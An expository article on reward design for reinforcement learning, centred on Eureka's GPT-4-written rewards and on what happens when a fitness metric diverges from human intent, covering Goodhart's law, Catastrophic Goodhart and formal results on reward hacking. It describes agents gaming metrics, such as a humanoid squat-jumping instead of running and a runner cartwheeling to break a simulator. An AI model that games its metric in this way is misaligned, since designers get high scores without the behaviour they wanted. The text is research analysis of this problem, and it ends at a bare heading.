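# Reward design when the task metric diverges from human intent or does not exist

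## Reward functions, fitness functions and human intent

Reward design means choosing what to reward an agent for in reinforcement learning, which trains a program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula turns the results into a number, and training adjusts the agent to raise that number. Researchers have mostly written the formula by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a 2023 survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. The paper's system, also called Eureka, has a large language model write a candidate formula as computer code. An agent trains on that formula, and its score on a fixed test guides the model's next attempt. This works as intended only if the test measures what people want. Tests often do so imperfectly, and some tasks have no test.

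### How an agent learns from reward

At each moment the agent's environment is in some *state*. For a simulated robot, the state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles, velocity and torso height. The agent picks an *action*, for instance a force at each joint, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and a *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each state and action. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward over time, usually discounted so that earlier reward counts for more.

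The reward function R is the only part of this arrangement that specifies the task. But the same reward can give very different results under different training settings, as Ma and colleagues point out. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reusing pieces of reward code, therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that the choice of R entirely determines the behaviour the agent learns.

The obvious reward is one given only for success. In one of Eureka's test tasks, a pair of simulated hands must pour from a kettle into a bucket, and an attempt counts as a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket in the simulator's units of length. A reward given only at that point is *sparse*. An untrained policy moves the hands mostly at random and almost never gets the spout that close, so nearly every attempt receives zero and the training algorithm can't distinguish promising attempts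 from hopeless ones.

A *shaped* reward gives credit for partial progress. The human-written reward for the kettle task penalizes the agent for the distance between its fingers and the two handles. Once both hands are close enough, it adds a term that grows as the spout nears the bucket. Policies trained with this reward still succeeded only 11% of the time. GPT-4, the language model inside Eureka, then revised the reward, and the success rate rose to 91% with the same hands, kettle and definition of success.

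If shaping rewards an agent too much for gripping the handles, the agent can score well by gripping them forever and never pouring. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes this as a trade-off. A reward that is easy to learn from may pull the agent away from the goal, while a reward that sticks closely to the goal may be too sparse to learn from.

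### The reward design problem

If the reward can differ from success, designers need a way to decide which reward is best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), written for cognitive scientists, bases its answer on evolution. Hunger, thirst and curiosity drive an animal from moment to moment, and they presumably evolved because animals that had them left more offspring. The paper therefore separates the reward, which drives learning during a lifetime, from a *fitness function*, F, which scores the whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is the one whose agent has the highest expected fitness.

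Later papers on robotics restate this as the *reward design problem*, with four ingredients. M is a world model: the states, the actions, and how actions change states. The set 𝓡 contains the candidate reward functions. A learning procedure, 𝒜, takes a reward function and returns a trained policy. F takes a policy and returns a single number. The problem is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

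Under this formula, the designer trains an agent in M on each candidate reward function R, scores the resulting policy with F, averages the scores over any randomness, and keeps the R with the highest average. In the 2009 version, the randomness includes the draw of the environment, because Singh and his co-authors wanted rewards that work across many environments. The learning procedure's search for a good policy given R is nested inside the designer's search for a good R given F, so each step of the designer's search requires at least one complete training run. *STRIDE* (2025), which applies the definition to walking and running humanoids, and *MLREF* both still use it with only small changes of notation.

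### Why the best reward is usually not the metric

If fitness is the goal, a natural suggestion is to set the reward function R equal to the fitness function F and skip the outer search.

Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid, which barriers divided into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between animals. Eating relieved hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added one to the animal's fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at every step. The reward could depend only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

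| State of the animal | Fitness gained per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Fitness is the same in the first two rows, but the best reward gives a hungry animal 0.04 less per step if it is also thirsty. (The difference between the last two rows matters little because the animal is so rarely free of hunger.) That penalty leads the animal to the water, which it needs before it can eat. Fitness-based rewards ignore thirst and only distinguish fed steps from unfed ones, and every reward function that beat the best of them included some penalty for thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the animal did not eat often enough. The most literal fitness-based reward, positive when the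 animal is fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly.

In a second experiment the food was inside boxes, and in one condition no food appeared for the first half of the animal's life, so fitness stayed at zero whatever the animal did. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal a slightly smaller penalty for opening a box than for doing anything else. Animals with this reward learned to open boxes before there was any food in them, while animals with a fitness-based reward had to start learning when the food appeared. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues on the same framework, concludes that rewards lie on a continuum, according to how directly the behaviour they encourage leads to fitness.

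Given unlimited time, an animal rewarded only for fitness could also learn that it has to drink, but its time is limited. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued more generally that a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps because real agents have limits. Their test case was a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors, where the designer cares only about worms eaten. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead. With a short horizon, it often saw no worm within reach, so no direction offered a reward and it wandered at random. They added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently from its current position, which made it search systematically. At intermediate horizons, the bonus in some cases helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. At a horizon of eight steps, enough to see a worm from anywhere,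 the bonus no longer helped.

The bonus made a large difference when the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. A bird rewarded only for eating ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 600 and a bird with the bonus ate about 7,450. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own goal. But any agent people can build has limits, so its designer may need R to differ from F.

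### A humanoid told to run

In the worm experiments, the designer's goal was defined as the number of worms eaten. Goals in engineering tasks are less clear-cut. Another of Eureka's tasks is described as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and here it helps to distinguish the reward function, the fitness function and the human intent.

The first is the reward that the humanoid trains on. In one run, GPT-4's first attempt rewarded forward velocity and penalized energy use, joints at the limit of their range, and falling over. The second is the metric that scores the finished policy, which is forward speed, measured as the distance gained from one time step to the next. The third is what the designer wants, including whatever the designer did not write down. Presumably that is close to what anyone pictures on hearing the word "run": an upright body, alternating legs, and a gait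 that looks as if it could continue without a fall. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* makes the same distinction between the reward function, the benchmark score and the task objective.

The humanoid trained on this first reward moved in what Ma and colleagues described as a forward squat jump. To a person watching, this was plainly not running, but the metric measures forward speed and not gait, so a squat jump that covers the ground as fast as a run scores the same.

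There can therefore be two gaps. The first is between R and F, when a policy trained on R scores lower on F than a policy trained on some other reward would, as happened with the human-written kettle reward. R and F can be quite different formulas without such a gap, as the thirsty animal showed. The second is between F and human intent, when a policy scores well on F but people still don't want it.

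Searching for rewards with F as the guide can close only the gap between R and F. Suppose one candidate reward produces an upright runner and another produces a jumper, and both move at 6 metres per second. They score equally on F, so the search does not favour the runner. If the jumper reaches 6.1, the search keeps the jumper, and a more thorough search will find and keep it more reliably. The search might still produce a natural run by luck, or because running is the fastest gait for that body, but it does not select for naturalness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also concludes that better search helps only to the extent that its objective captures what people want.

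The formal problem leaves out this second gap because it takes F as given. According to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), F can come from metrics that a human operator provides, or a system can determine it automatically. Either way, F is an attempt to write the goal down, and it can be wrong. Eureka's definition calls F the "ground truth" reward function, which fairly describes its role in the search but does not show that it is right.

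### Metrics that give no reasons, and tasks that have no metric

Ma and colleagues describe F as a *black-box* function, meaning that the search can only submit a policy and receive a score. The people running the experiment may know that F is a single line of code for forward speed, but the search gets no explanation of the score and no gradient to indicate which small change to the reward would raise it. For example, a humanoid might score badly because it fell over or because it walked slowly, and the score does not distinguish the two. Eureka partly compensates by also giving the language model statistics from training. These can help explain a low score, but they cannot show that a high score went to the wrong behaviour.

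All of this assumes that F exists. It does for the kettle, because a fixed rule about distance can decide whether a rollout succeeded. An *open-ended task* is one whose success no fixed rule can determine, such as "build a nice house" or "drive well". People can often tell a good result from a bad one when they see it, but they have no formula to give the search. Without an F to maximise, the reward design problem is not well-defined, even with a better language model or more computing power.

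After a series of experiments that compare rewards on a fixed metric F, Eureka notes that F may not fully match human intent and may not be available in many open-ended tasks. It proposes having a person watch the behaviour and describe in words what should change. Both problems arise to some extent in its test case, the humanoid, because speed has a good metric but "running in a stable gait", which the paper lists among the behaviours that are hard to specify mathematically, has none.

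## How automated reward search depends on the fitness function

Eureka's automated search can run without a person watching the agents because the benchmark supplies a fitness function F, which the search uses to determine whether one reward is better than another.

### From a task description to a reward

The search starts from a task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and source code from the simulator. Ma and colleagues use a script to extract only the code that computes the agent's observations, so the prompt includes the available variables, such as torso position and joint angles, but not the environment's original reward. They also prompt GPT-4 to return the total reward together with its *components*, the separate terms that make it up.

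1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently from the same prompt. Some of them crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. Each working program trains one policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. F scores the policies.
4. The program with the highest score goes into the next prompt, along with a *reward reflection*, which is a text summary of how its training went.
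5. GPT-4 writes 16 new programs that try to improve on that one. Earlier winners drop out of the prompt, so GPT-4 works only from the latest.

A run consists of five rounds of 16 reward programs each and returns the highest-scoring program from any round. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs for each task, which gives 400 reward programs and up to 400 trained policies per task, or up to 11,600 policies for the paper's 29 tasks. Watching videos of that many policies would be tedious, which is a practical reason to score them with a formula.

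The choice of winner matters because candidates from the same prompt can differ widely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of its own implementation of Eureka, with eight candidates, on a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight ran without errors, but the policies they produced ranged from one that succeeded 89% of the time to one that never succeeded.

### Where F enters

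F picks the winner of each round. If $R_1, \dots, R_{16}$ are the candidates, the one that survives is

$$R_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{k} \; F(\mathcal{A}_M(R_k))$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R_k)$ is the policy that results from training on $R_k$. F then picks the best program across the five rounds, and the best of the five runs supplies the main published scores.

The reward reflection also gives GPT-4 the value of F at ten points during training, and the prompt includes advice to rewrite the whole reward if "success rates" stay near zero. In the humanoid task, these values are labeled `consecutive_successes` and climb from −0.05 to 3.67. They measure forward speed, so the prompt presents moving fast as success.

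Ma and colleagues use F both to guide the search and to compute the published result. They train five new policies on the winning reward, take each policy's highest value of F across ten checkpoints, and average the five values.

### What the fitness functions measure

The fitness functions are short, and most fit on one line of code. The table describes seven of them.

| Task | What the description asks for | What F measures | What F leaves out |
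|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained per time step | Gait, posture |
| Four-legged robot (Anymal) | Follow target velocities | Error in linear and angular velocity, as a negative number | Gait, energy use |
| Cabinet | Open the cabinet door | Whether the door has moved past 0.39 | How the arm opens it |
| Kettle | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | The water, and the tilt of the kettle |
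| Scissors | Open scissors with two hands | Whether the joint position is above −0.3 | Whether both hands take part |
| Bottle cap | Open a bottle without letting the cap fall | Whether a distance, presumably from cap to bottle, exceeds 0.03 | Whether the cap falls |
| Push block | Push two blocks to their goals | Full credit for both blocks, half for the left block alone | Any credit for the right block alone |

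Some of these omissions are probably harmless. A door that has moved past 0.39 is open, and most people who set this task would accept any reasonable way of opening it. The kettle metric is worse, because a policy that holds the kettle upright with its spout at the bucket counts as a success even if no water comes out. Eureka's 91% on this task is the rate at which the spout gets close to the bucket, which may differ from the rate at which water would end up inside. The bottle-cap metric has a similar flaw, since a cap that drops to the floor is also more than 0.03 from the bottle. The benchmark's half credit in the block task looks arbitrary.

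In three of the four door tasks, F contradicts the task description. The described task for DoorOpenInward is to close an open door, but success under F requires a door-handle distance greater than 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open. DoorCloseInward and DoorCloseOutward have the opposite mismatch. The task names suggest that F is right and the descriptions are wrong. The search's dependence on F helps here, because a reward that teaches the hands to follow the mistaken description will score badly and be discarded. If F were wrong instead, the search would discard the correct reward in the same way.

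### Why the search cannot detect an error in F

Suppose two designers give Eureka the same task description, simulator and F, but one accepts any fast movement and the other wants a natural run. Because the inputs are identical, Eureka returns the same reward to both, apart from random variation. An error in F here means a difference between F and what the designer wants. The search has no information about what the designer wants beyond the task description, so it has nothing else to compare F with.

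GPT-4's general knowledge is a partial exception, because it brings in some information about human intent that F lacks. Its training data includes a great deal about running, and in one of the published examples it added a term for upright posture that nobody had asked for. But F still determines whether the search keeps such a term. If an upright posture slows the humanoid, a candidate without the term will score higher and replace the one that has it.

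In principle, GPT-4 could also use the reflection to spot unintended behavior. For example, it could suspect a crouching gait if average torso height fell steadily while speed rose. But the prompt does not ask it to look for such signs, and a revised reward would still have to score highest on F to be selected.

### What reward reflection adds

The score from the fitness function F does not show why a reward did well or badly. The reflection partly makes up for this by listing the value of every reward component, the value of F and the episode length at regular intervals during training.

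The kettle task shows what these statistics can reveal. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the human-written reward as a starting point, along with statistics from a training run in which the success rate never exceeded 1%. That rate alone doesn't explain the failure, but the reward components are more informative. The right hand's summed fingertip distance to its handle fell from 0.93 to about 0.4. The left hand's fell from 1.47 but then mostly stayed above 0.8. The reward for bringing the spout to the bucket applies only when both distances are below 0.7, so it stayed close to zero.

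The human-written code also has a flaw that may explain this. Once both hands are close enough to the handles, the spout term is 0.5 minus twice the distance from the spout to the bucket. The term is negative at any distance above 0.25, so the agent can avoid the penalty by keeping one hand away from its handle. GPT-4 noted the term's small size and the near-zero success rate, but not this flaw, and replaced the term with 5 × (1 − 2 × distance), which is positive at any distance below 0.5. This doubles the distance within which the term rewards the agent for keeping both hands close to the handles. The change may explain part of the rise to 91%, although the same revision also rescaled the terms for the hands.

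The statistics are easy to misread, however. In the humanoid example, the posture component stayed between about 3.25 and 3.31 at every reported point of training, while speed rose from roughly zero to 3.67. The prompt describes a flat component as one that training has failed to optimize, so GPT-4 concluded that posture had little effect, rescaled the component and added a penalty for energy use. But the component was the exponential of torso height, so a value of 3.27 corresponds to a height of about 1.18 throughout. It may have been flat because the torso was already at a good height and stayed there. After the revision, the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, so the humanoid moved faster, but its posture may not have improved.

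A revision can also win for reasons unrelated to the one GPT-4 gives. In a task where a hand turns an object to target orientations, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. As written, the penalty is

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)} \quad \text{for } \omega > 5$$

where $\omega$ is the angular speed. This is close to 1 just above the threshold and shrinks to almost nothing by $\omega = 6$, so very fast spinning costs the agent practically nothing. The score nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search, so the gain could be luck, or the odd penalty might help in some way that GPT-4 did not intend. Either way, Eureka ranks the reward by its score and does not check that the code matches the explanation.

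Ma and colleagues tested how much reflection helps by removing everything except the values of F from the feedback. The average normalized score on the nine Isaac tasks (those included with the Isaac Gym simulator) fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on tasks with many state variables. A later paper, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, switched 30 design choices on and off across nine other tasks and found that only four clearly helped. Those four included summarizing the feedback and using task success as the fitness score, but not feedback on individual components. The two papers used different tasks and surrounding methods, so the later result does not refute the 28.6% drop, but the benefit of component feedback may not carry over to other settings.

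### The results, as measured on F

The main experiment covers 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine are the Isaac tasks, and the other twenty, from a benchmark called Dexterity, involve a pair of simulated hands. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those that the benchmarks' own designers had written. To put the Isaac tasks on a common scale, they used

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

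where each name stands for the value of F that the corresponding policy reaches, and "Sparse" is a policy trained directly on F. A score of 0 means that Eureka's reward does no better than F itself would as a reward, and a score of 1 means that it matches the human-written one. On the Dexterity tasks they reported success rates.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matches or exceeds the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure appears to include ties. For the 52%, they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few extreme values, such as 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward, would not dominate the average.

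The comparison is reasonably fair as a measure of F. The training settings were tuned to work well with the human-written rewards, which if anything puts Eureka at a disadvantage. However, Eureka's reward is the best of up to 400 candidates selected on F, and the human designers probably tried far fewer. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky ones, but the five fresh training runs at the end should remove most of this effect. Eureka therefore probably does find rewards that lead to higher F.

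Several further experiments support the same conclusion:

- Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts, so revision helps beyond the number of tries.
- With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, performance fell but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most Isaac tasks.
- On a humanoid in a different simulator, Eureka's reward reached a forward velocity of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official one.
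- When the search started from the human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task in the test. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

The benefit of revision seems to depend on how hard the task is. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave its implementation of Eureka a budget of 16 candidates and varied the number of rounds they were split across. The number of rounds made no difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, a single round of 16 did worst.

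All of these results measure F, even on tasks such as the kettle, where F leaves out something important. This matters less where F covers nearly everything that people want. In Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand spins a pen, and each pass through a fixed sequence of orientations counts as a cycle. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained further on the sequence, after which it completed many cycles in a row. It is hard to see how a policy could complete those cycles without spinning the pen.

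Resemblance to human-written rewards doesn't seem to provide a separate check on Eureka's rewards. Ma and colleagues computed the correlation between the two on the same recorded moments of training, and most of the Eureka rewards that beat the human ones correlated only weakly with them. The correlation was weaker on harder tasks. For the cabinet reward that scored 11.98, it was −0.30, so moments that had high values under the human-written reward tended to have low values under GPT-4's. When the two rewards diverged in this way, F alone determined which was better.

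Eureka's later rounds do not bring its rewards closer to the benchmark's own. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's, ignoring differences due only to shaping, and found that it grew slightly on average over five rounds. Closeness to the benchmark's reward also had almost no correlation with the final score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another).

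### Later systems keep F

Most later systems change how the search proceeds but still rely on F. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces Eureka's single surviving candidate with a tree of candidates, but still uses F to score the branches and define the goal. It also has the language model rate each reward in advance, because F is often near zero early in a search and gives little guidance, but this rating counts for less as the search goes on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists twelve methods that revise rewards after training, and eight of them rank candidates by the benchmark score, at least in their automated versions.

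*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a system meant to reduce this dependence. CARD keeps recordings of earlier attempts and trains on a new reward only if that reward generally gives successful attempts more reward per step than failed ones. This avoids a good deal of training and does not require F to rank the candidates. But CARD still relies on the environment's success signal to identify which attempts succeeded. In the kettle task, that signal would again be the distance from the spout to the bucket.

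## What follows when an imperfect metric is maximised

Eureka and most of its successors keep the policy that scores highest on the fitness function F. Let U be how well a policy serves human intent, as judged by someone who could assess it fully. When F and U differ, choosing by F could still give people much of what they want, or it could do no better than choosing at random.

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. It is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The amount of damage depends on the kind of error in the metric.

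### Choosing the best of 16 policies

Suppose that F = U + X, where X is the metric's error. Across policies, U and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search keeps the policy with the highest F.

| Policies compared | Winner's expected F | Winner's expected U | Expected U if people could choose by U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
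| 80 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 2.43 |

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. F has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's F averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. U and X contribute equally to the variation in F, so on average half of the winner's F, or 1.25, comes from U and the other half is error. The two rows match the number of candidates in one Eureka round and one Eureka run, although Eureka's later candidates build on earlier ones, so they are not independent draws.

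The selected policy's score is twice its expected U, and choosing by F gives up about 30% of the improvement available from choosing by U. But people still benefit from the search, and they benefit more with 80 candidates than with 16. A winner that scores 2.50 has only about a 4% chance of being worse than the average candidate. Even if the error had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 16 would have an expected U of 0.79, though its expected score of 3.95 would be very misleading.

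*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and describes it as the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a score for its likely error. Discounting would give people realistic expectations, but it would not change which policy scores highest, since halving every score leaves the ranking the same.

### Rare but enormous errors

More search always helps in this model because very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one policy in 50 triggers a simulator fault that adds a huge, random amount to the policy's score regardless of U. If any candidate triggers the fault, the winner will be one that does, and its U will be 0 on average.

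With 16 candidates, there is a 72% chance that none triggers the fault, and the winner's expected U is about 0.90. With 80 candidates, the chance is 20% and the expected U is 0.34. With 400, both are practically zero. Expected U rises until there are about 14 candidates and then falls, while the winning score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as this kind of selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

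Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out which errors have this effect. Roughly, a distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When a sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual cause is one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. A top score on F is then mostly error. For a search that accepts only policies above a threshold t, they proved that

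$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[U \mid F \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[U]$$

so the accepted policies end up no better than average. The proof requires the error to be independent of U and slightly more than heavy-tailed, and it requires U to have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. If the error is independent and has a very light tail, as a normal distribution does, and U has no upper limit, then the expected U of the accepted policies grows without limit.

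Selection can stop helping even when the error is light-tailed, if the error is not independent of U. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which this happens although the error averages zero at every level of U. Policies with U between −1 and 1 have noisy scores, with a standard deviation of 2, while all other policies have exact scores. A score of 10 can come from an outstanding policy with U = 10, or from a middling one with U near 1 and an error near 9. A U of 10 is 10 standard deviations from the mean, but an error of 9 is only 4.5, so nearly all policies with that score are middling. (The paper gives the limiting value of U as 0. It appears to be 1, because the noisy policies with U closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, but U stops rising either way.) Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that dependence does not change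 the nature of the effect when both goal and error are light-tailed, which presumably holds under conditions that exclude this case.

The outcome can also be worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the metric's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

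It is hard to know in advance which case applies to a given fitness function. Kwa and colleagues found mostly normal-looking scores from two neural networks that score text, but this is weak evidence about a fitness function written as a line of code in a physics simulator. A metric that records only success or failure, like the one for the kettle, can't produce an enormous error, though it can still count a failure as a success. Forward speed has no such cap, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated runner that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

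One could also check directly whether higher-scoring candidates are better. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates this for a fixed pool from an audited sample, and uses the estimate to decide when further selection has become risky. The method requires someone to supply the true quality of the audited candidates.

### Attributes that the metric leaves out

An omission from the metric F can do more systematic damage than random error, because a policy may be able to raise F by sacrificing whatever F leaves out.

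*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the squared attributes at 100. The metric F includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

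Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. If the system always uses its full resources and treats each pair alike, maximising F takes it through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | F | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the second row, increasing F also increases U, by 4 units. After that, the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains in revenue and engagement, and U ends below its starting point. A designer who checked only the early results would have good reason to trust F.

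The decline stops at 14.14 here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed metric that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes U below any given level, regardless of the algorithm used. Roughly, the conditions are that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute, or rising costs, can satisfy the first condition. The theorem concerns unlimited optimisation and does not predict when the decline begins.

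The argument depends on competition for resources. A humanoid's joints can supply only so much force, and force used to keep the gait steady and upright may not be available for speed. If so, maximising a metric for speed will tend to reduce steadiness. If another attribute had no connection to speed, leaving it out of F would not tend to reduce it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies within the same model. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which guarantees that any gain in F is a gain in U. In the example, this would permit no gain, because the system starts with all its resources in use. The other is to keep changing the metric. At each point, the designer measures how much U would rise per unit of resources used on each attribute, and puts the most valuable attributes in F. This figure starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being,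 so the original F is the right choice at first. When all four attributes are at 5, their figures are equal and the system should stop. This remedy works if the system does not waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react, and if they know what they value most at each stage.

### When maximising a metric is always safe

A metric could differ from U and still never mislead anyone. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the functions rank in opposite orders:

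$$J_F(\pi) < J_F(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_U(\pi) > J_U(\pi')$$

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If there are no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises F can never lower U.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A metric that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two.

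The safe metric is no longer safe if the robot can act at random, because behaviour that is worse for the owner can then score higher. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable on it must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them is trivial, valuing every policy equally. Roughly, the condition holds if the set includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Small changes to the policy can shift these frequencies in every possible direction, so if F and U weight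 them differently, some shift raises F and lowers U. The theorem still applies when policies that score badly on F are excluded, because the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best score also contains an open set.

A finite set of policies leaves out nearly all small changes to the policies in it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for such a set, every reward function has at least one other reward function that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, requiring that the policies' visit frequencies, treated as points in space, do not all lie on one line. The points for two policies always lie on one line, and if U ranks those policies differently, a non-trivial metric can only agree with U's ranking or reverse it.

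A round of Eureka compares only 16 policies, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. The finite-set theorem guarantees that some unhackable metric exists, but the designer's F may not be one, and the designer has to write F before knowing which policies the search will produce. In the normal model above, F and U disagree about a quarter of all pairs, or about 30 of the 120 pairs among 16 policies, so F is almost certainly hackable. Choosing by F still improves U by 1.25 on average. When a search keeps a single winner, hackability is therefore weak evidence of harm, since most of the misranked pairs do not involve the winner. Skalse and colleagues also point out that hacking may not occur even when a metric is hackable.

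Their theorem applies more directly to the training inside each step of the search. In that training, the learning algorithm adjusts action probabilities continuously to raise the reward function R, so R is hackable with respect to U unless it is trivial or ranks every policy as U does. This result assumes that U can be expressed as a reward for each state and action, but a preference for a steady gait may depend on longer stretches of movement.

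### Treating the metric as evidence

None of this requires a designer to discard F, as long as the agent does not take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. Singh and colleagues' reward design problem starts from a known goal and looks for a reward. Inverse reward design starts from the reward and works back to the goal, on the assumption that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. With M for those settings, the assumption is

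$$P(F \mid U, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U(\xi)]\big)$$

where ξ is a rollout of an agent that approximately optimises F in M, and β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible U, given the F that the designer wrote.

The test case is a robot in a grid world. The designer expects dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot's real environment also contains lava. Because the designer never considered lava, they could have written the same reward whether or not they minded it, so the robot remains uncertain about how bad lava is. It samples several possible versions of U and plans for the worst of them, which leads it around the lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through.

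The method also worked when two sensors agreed in the designer's settings but disagreed about lava. It reduced contact with lava when the robot had raw numerical observations instead of terrain labels, but did less well when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Inverse reward design needs a description of the settings the designer had in mind and a set of possible goals that includes something close to the right one. The 2017 version also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features and has to solve a planning problem many times. The method makes the robot cautious about everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

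Inverse reward design has a more basic problem with Eureka's humanoid. The method addresses settings that the designers did not foresee, and assumes that maximising F works well in the ones they did. But the squat jump appeared in the simulator for which they wrote F. If maximising speed there produces a squat jump, then under inverse reward design, that would be evidence that the designers want squat jumps.

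### Staying close to a trusted policy

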